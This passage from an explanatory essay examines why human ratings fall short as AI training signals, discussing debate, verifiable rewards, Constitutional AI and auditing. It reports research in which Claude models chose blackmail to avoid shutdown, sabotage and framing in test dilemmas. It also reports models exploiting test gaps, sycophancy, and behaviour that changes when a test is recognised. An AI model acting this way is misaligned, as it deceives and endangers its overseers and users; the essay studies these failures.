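Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about 52% overall. The researchers used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each, so some of this difference may come from the stories. Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely than other judges to have chosen it (48% against 63%). Noticing a trick may protect people from it, or, since the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, people may have been readier to see tricks in an argument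 they had already rejected.

One response is to use several judges. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps if its members have different ones. If the jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify it, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. Weighting votes by confidence worked well for Carro and colleagues, but their debaters argued for fixed statements and could not learn the judges' weaknesses.

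Assistance can nearly eliminate errors caused by missing information. The warfarin rater needed one fact, and judges who couldn't read a story benefited from an opposing debater who could quote it. The evidence suggests that assistance helps less when people reason badly or respond to style, because they bring the same weaknesses to the debate. Breaking a question into smaller ones can still reduce these errors if people judge the smaller ones more accurately. A developer can test whether they do by using questions with known answers, but an AI trained to win may then find smaller questions on which people do worse.

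A new treatment with unknown long-term effects is harder. A debate about it might come down to whether a particular change in the liver will cause harm after 20 years. If nobody knows, the judge would have to prefer an honest admission of that to a confident and well-argued guess.

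## What should human ratings be used for if they cannot define quality?

Developers already train AI systems on signals other than ratings. They run tests on programs, check proofs with software and have models compare answers with written principles. People still make judgements when they choose the tests or write the principles, so one mistake there can affect the score of every output.

### Rewards that a machine can check

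A verifiable reward is a training score that comes from a mechanical check instead of a human judging each output. In the simplest version, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Confident prose doesn't raise the score, because it doesn't change whether a program passes its tests.

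A problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how this works for proofs. It asks for every real number α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, for every positive whole number n,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. If α is 2, the sum is n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n. If α is 1, the sum for n = 2 is 3, which is not a multiple of 2. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which had trained by attempting problems in the formal language Lean, proved that the solutions are exactly the even integers. Lean checked every step of the proof, so nobody's opinion of the argument affected the result.

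But people had translated the problem into Lean, and Lean can't check whether a translation matches what its author meant. In the formal theorem, the set of numbers that meet the condition equals the set of even integers. If the translators had let the AI describe the second set in any terms, it could have repeated the condition. Lean would have accepted a proof that the set equals itself, and the problem would have remained unsolved.

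Some translation mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets customers overdraw, and a programmer writes the requirement as "balance − withdrawal ≥ 0". If the programmer uses Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so the statement is true for every balance and withdrawal. The programmer can prove it in one line even if the software lets a customer with £3 take out £5.

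A proof checker also can't determine whether a result matters. An AI rewarded for every accepted proof could endlessly prove theorems like 1,437 + 2,806 = 4,243. Someone still has to choose the problems and read the formal statements, though this is usually much less work than checking the proofs.

Tests for computer programs leave more to human judgement because they cover only the cases that someone chose. A program that stores the right answers to 20 test cases will pass all 20 and fail on everything else. Hidden tests make this trick harder, but they won't expose a leaked password if nobody thought to test for one. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment showed how a model can learn to exploit such gaps.

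Despite these limits, Zhao and colleagues credit verifiable rewards with the greatest advances in reasoning, tool use and acting independently. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家) gives figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training, yet o1 scored 142.5 on an index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either model but scored 137.

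According to Kaplan, large-scale reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. The comparison doesn't separate verifiable rewards from other kinds of reward. Kaplan also warns that flawed training environments can lead AI agents to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

Many useful tasks have no such check. Zhao and colleagues mention trip planning, creative writing and research reports, where success is a matter of degree. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The three researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

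The rejected papers don't show why models do so much worse at open-ended research. Such research may be harder, or models may do worse because developers have no reliable reward to train them with. If the argument about raters is right, we would expect the second explanation to hold. Testing it would require training similar models on the same open-ended task with rewards of different quality.

Developers can make more work checkable by turning human judgements into a fixed benchmark. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed and tested training methods, and kept improving their benchmark scores. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and also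 worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could use objective benchmarks to test whether a fix worked. They note that on tasks that are hard to supervise, flawed human judgement could lead people to miss an AI researcher's errors. But people also had to decide what the benchmarks should count as deception or sycophancy. If a sycophancy benchmark included only obvious flattery, a method could score well without reducing subtler flattery.

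### Written principles and AI judges

Where no mechanical check exists, developers can write down what they want and have a model apply it. Anthropic introduced this approach, called Constitutional AI, in 2022:

1. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers using a list of principles and rewrote them. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better followed a principle. Anthropic fitted a reward model to these choices and used it for reinforcement learning, much as in RLHF.

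The AI's comparisons replaced human ratings of harmlessness, but people still supplied the ratings of helpfulness.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a constitution that explains Anthropic's intentions and the reasons for them, replacing one that was mostly a list of separate principles. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter*, Anthropic uses the new constitution to create training data and limits rigid rules to a few absolute prohibitions. The company's example of a rule that could backfire is to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics. A model that followed this rule mechanically might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping the person it is talking to.

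Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether explanations make training work better. They placed Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the AI could achieve its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did so, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

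| Extra training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well and discussed its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this second kind of training | About 1% |

To get the better examples, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about honesty, uncertainty and respect for rules while it wrote. They removed those instructions before training, so the model had to learn the behaviour and the reasoning without them.

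A more efficient method trained the model on conversations that didn't resemble the tests at all. In them, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of about 85 million. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without it, the model still made harmful choices 19% of the time.

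Training on the advice also improved results on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour, whereas training on the dilemmas mainly improved scores on similar dilemmas. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

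Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with the reward model Anthropic used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This worked even worse than selecting examples only for good behaviour, which had reduced harmful choices to 15%. The researchers think the reward model was poorly calibrated about how an AI should act in these situations. Most of the relevant training data was ordinary chats in which the AI had no tools.

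Kutasov and colleagues also think this lack of coverage was largely responsible for the blackmail. If so, nobody had asked the raters about anything like blackmail, so they hadn't endorsed it by mistake. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that explanations help a model apply good values in new situations than that explanations correct errors raters share. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods don't replace good rewards, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

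Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey says that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the weak results from training on the dilemmas themselves. It also makes the success of the advice conversations look more like an exception than a general solution, especially as those experiments used older, smaller models and a limited set of tests.

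### Whose errors do the principles carry?

A written principle reflects its writers' mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* says that many people inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models. Their mistakes can affect training more consistently than those of individual raters, because an AI judge applies the same text to every answer. If the writers had kept the rule about professional help, the judge might mark down every kind, sensible reply to someone whose cat had died.

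A bad principle is easier to find than a bias hidden in a million ratings. Anyone can read Claude's constitution, object to a sentence and suggest a better one. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi quotes the document's statement that parts of it may look "deeply wrong in retrospect" and points out that it doesn't specify who must approve changes. Anthropic still decides whether to correct the errors that readers find.

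The AI judge adds errors of its own. It may have learned enough pharmacology to reject the warfarin answer, but it may also have learned from earlier human ratings to favour long or agreeable answers. A principle that medical advice must be safe won't necessarily correct this bias.

In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, Claude wrote the dilemmas, answered them and revised the answers. The revisions helped even though Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes chose blackmail itself, which suggests that a model can recognise good conduct even if it doesn't always act that way. But revising the answers could not correct a misunderstanding of the constitution that appeared in both the original and revised versions.

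Measurements can have the same weakness. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label the values that Claude expressed in 309,815 conversations, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Sonnet 4.6 had written the answers in some of those conversations itself. If it mistook flattery for warmth when it wrote an answer, it could easily have made the same mistake when it labelled that answer. An independent set of human labels would help find such errors, provided that the labellers could tell flattery from warmth.

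### Where the person's reaction is the standard

Human ratings can measure qualities that depend on people's own reactions, such as whether a joke makes them laugh. Raters can't all be wrong about their own reactions in the way they can all be wrong about a drug interaction. Most of the remaining error is random, and more ratings reduce it. These qualities include much of tone and taste, and part of usefulness, such as whether an explanation was clear to the person who asked for it.

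To learn a user's taste, a model needs ratings from that user. Suppose 60% of users like dry humour and dislike puns, while the other 40% have the opposite taste. A model that learns the average preference will use dry humour with everyone and please 60% of them. A million more ratings from the same population won't raise that share, but a few ratings from each user could raise it close to 100%.

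Developers also have to choose which ratings to use, because people may rate advice differently once they know how it turned out. Training can change how people judge the AI, for example by making them more dependent on its approval. It is therefore safer to train an AI to get good ratings for the tone of a birthday message than for daily conversations with someone about their marriage.

Many outputs need to be judged on both how people react to them and whether they are factually correct. A patient on warfarin is the best judge of whether an answer was easy to understand, but usually not of whether it was safe. A developer could ask the patient to rate clarity, use an expert's rubric to score safety, and not let a high clarity score make up for a low safety score.

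| Task | Standard of quality | Do ratings reach it? | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | The proof follows from the axioms | Not needed | A proof checker, and a mathematician to read the formal statement |
| Writing a program | It does what the user needs, safely | Partly, as reviewers miss bugs | Tests, security checks and reports from later use |
| Summarising a document | The source supports every sentence | Partly, as raters may pass a mostly accurate summary | A separate check of each sentence |
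| Answering a medical question | Accurate and safe for this patient | Only with the right expertise and information | Expert rubrics and known outcomes |
| Telling a joke or choosing a tone | This person's reaction | Yes | Ratings from the same person over time |
| Advising on a personal conflict | What the user would endorse after hearing the other side | Poorly, as users tend to favour agreement | Written principles and later feedback |
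| Planning research or a new treatment | Results that may take years to appear | Mostly not | Debate, small trials and limits on how people use the plan |

### A few ratings to audit everything else

Ratings can also help when they are too expensive or unreliable to train on directly. A developer might use an AI judge for most of the scoring and have experts examine a small random sample. The experts could spend an hour on each answer, looking things up and breaking it into parts, which they couldn't do for every answer in training.

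Suppose the AI judge approves 10,000 medical answers. Pharmacists check 300 of them, chosen at random, and find 6 unsafe. The best estimate is that 2% of the approved answers are unsafe, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The developer would need roughly the same number of checks for 10 million approved answers, because precision depends mainly on sample size.

The same sample can correct an average score:

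estimated quality = judge's average score + average of (expert's score − judge's score) in the sample.

Suppose the judge gives 10,000 essays an average score of 70, and experts score a random sample of 200 an average of 8 points lower than the judge did. The estimated average is then 62. If the differences between the experts' and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 10/√200, or about 0.7 points. If the essays vary in quality with a standard deviation of 20 points, the experts' scores alone would give a standard error of about 1.4 points, so using the judge's scores as well halves the uncertainty, even though they are biased.

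This correction applies to the average, so it doesn't show which essays the judge overrated. It also assumes the experts are correct, although they can share errors too. An audit is most useful when the auditors have information that the main signal lacked, such as what later happened to the patient. Ghasemi and Crowley's trusted checks on raters worked for this reason.

Random samples also tend to miss rare failures. If one approved answer in 10,000 is lethal, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of including one. Because training can make a rare answer common if it scores highly, the developer needs a new sample after each round of training, and should also have people search deliberately for failures. Cases where the tests, the AI judge and the users disagree are a good place to look, though the developer can't estimate the overall error rate from a sample of disagreements.

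### Correcting failures as they appear

On one view, ratings are an adequate base for current systems as long as developers watch for failures and fix them. Ratings have made models much more helpful and truthful, and the flattery in the GPT-4o update lasted only days. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes two researchers who make a more general case for learning from mistakes. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, says safeguards can develop gradually along with models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought more speculative work was pointless, writes that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He expects progress to be too smooth for one new model to gain a decisive advantage.

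Neither is defending human ratings in particular, and the article argues that alignment remains unsolved. But if their argument is right, a developer can start with imperfect ratings and add a test or principle whenever a serious error appears. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes such a process. The company turns known failures into fixed tests, watches how models behave in training and real use, and has AI agents search for new failures. It acknowledges that each method has limits. For example, a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

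The opposing view is that ratings should not be the main training signal for systems whose work people can't check. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger (evhub) of Anthropic considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. He can consistently hold both opinions if the failures of current models are easier to see. A user can notice a chatbot's flattery much more easily than a subtle flaw in a month of an AI's security research. If a rater misses the flaw and rates the work favourably, the rating would reinforce whatever produced it.

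Checking may also get harder as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. The interpretability team is working on ways to monitor models' internal activity instead. Such monitoring could catch a model deliberately hiding a flaw, but it would help less with a mistake that neither the model nor the rater recognised.

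Commercial pressure makes developers less likely to wait for better checks. In Catalini and colleagues' economic model, the riskiest tasks are those cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because a company can profit from using AI on them while other people bear some of the cost of its mistakes. They point out that the first widely used AI products were for chat, images and short code, which people could check in seconds. Experience with those products is weak evidence about how reliable ratings are for longer and more consequential work.

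The two views mainly disagree about how soon people would discover a failure and how much harm it would do before then. When a chatbot drafts an email, the user sees the draft before sending it, so it is reasonable to train mostly on ratings and fix problems later. When an AI designs drugs or secures a power grid, the first clear sign of an error could be an injured patient or a blackout. In those cases, developers should have evidence besides ratings that the work is sound before they rely on it, and should limit what the AI can do when they lack that evidence.
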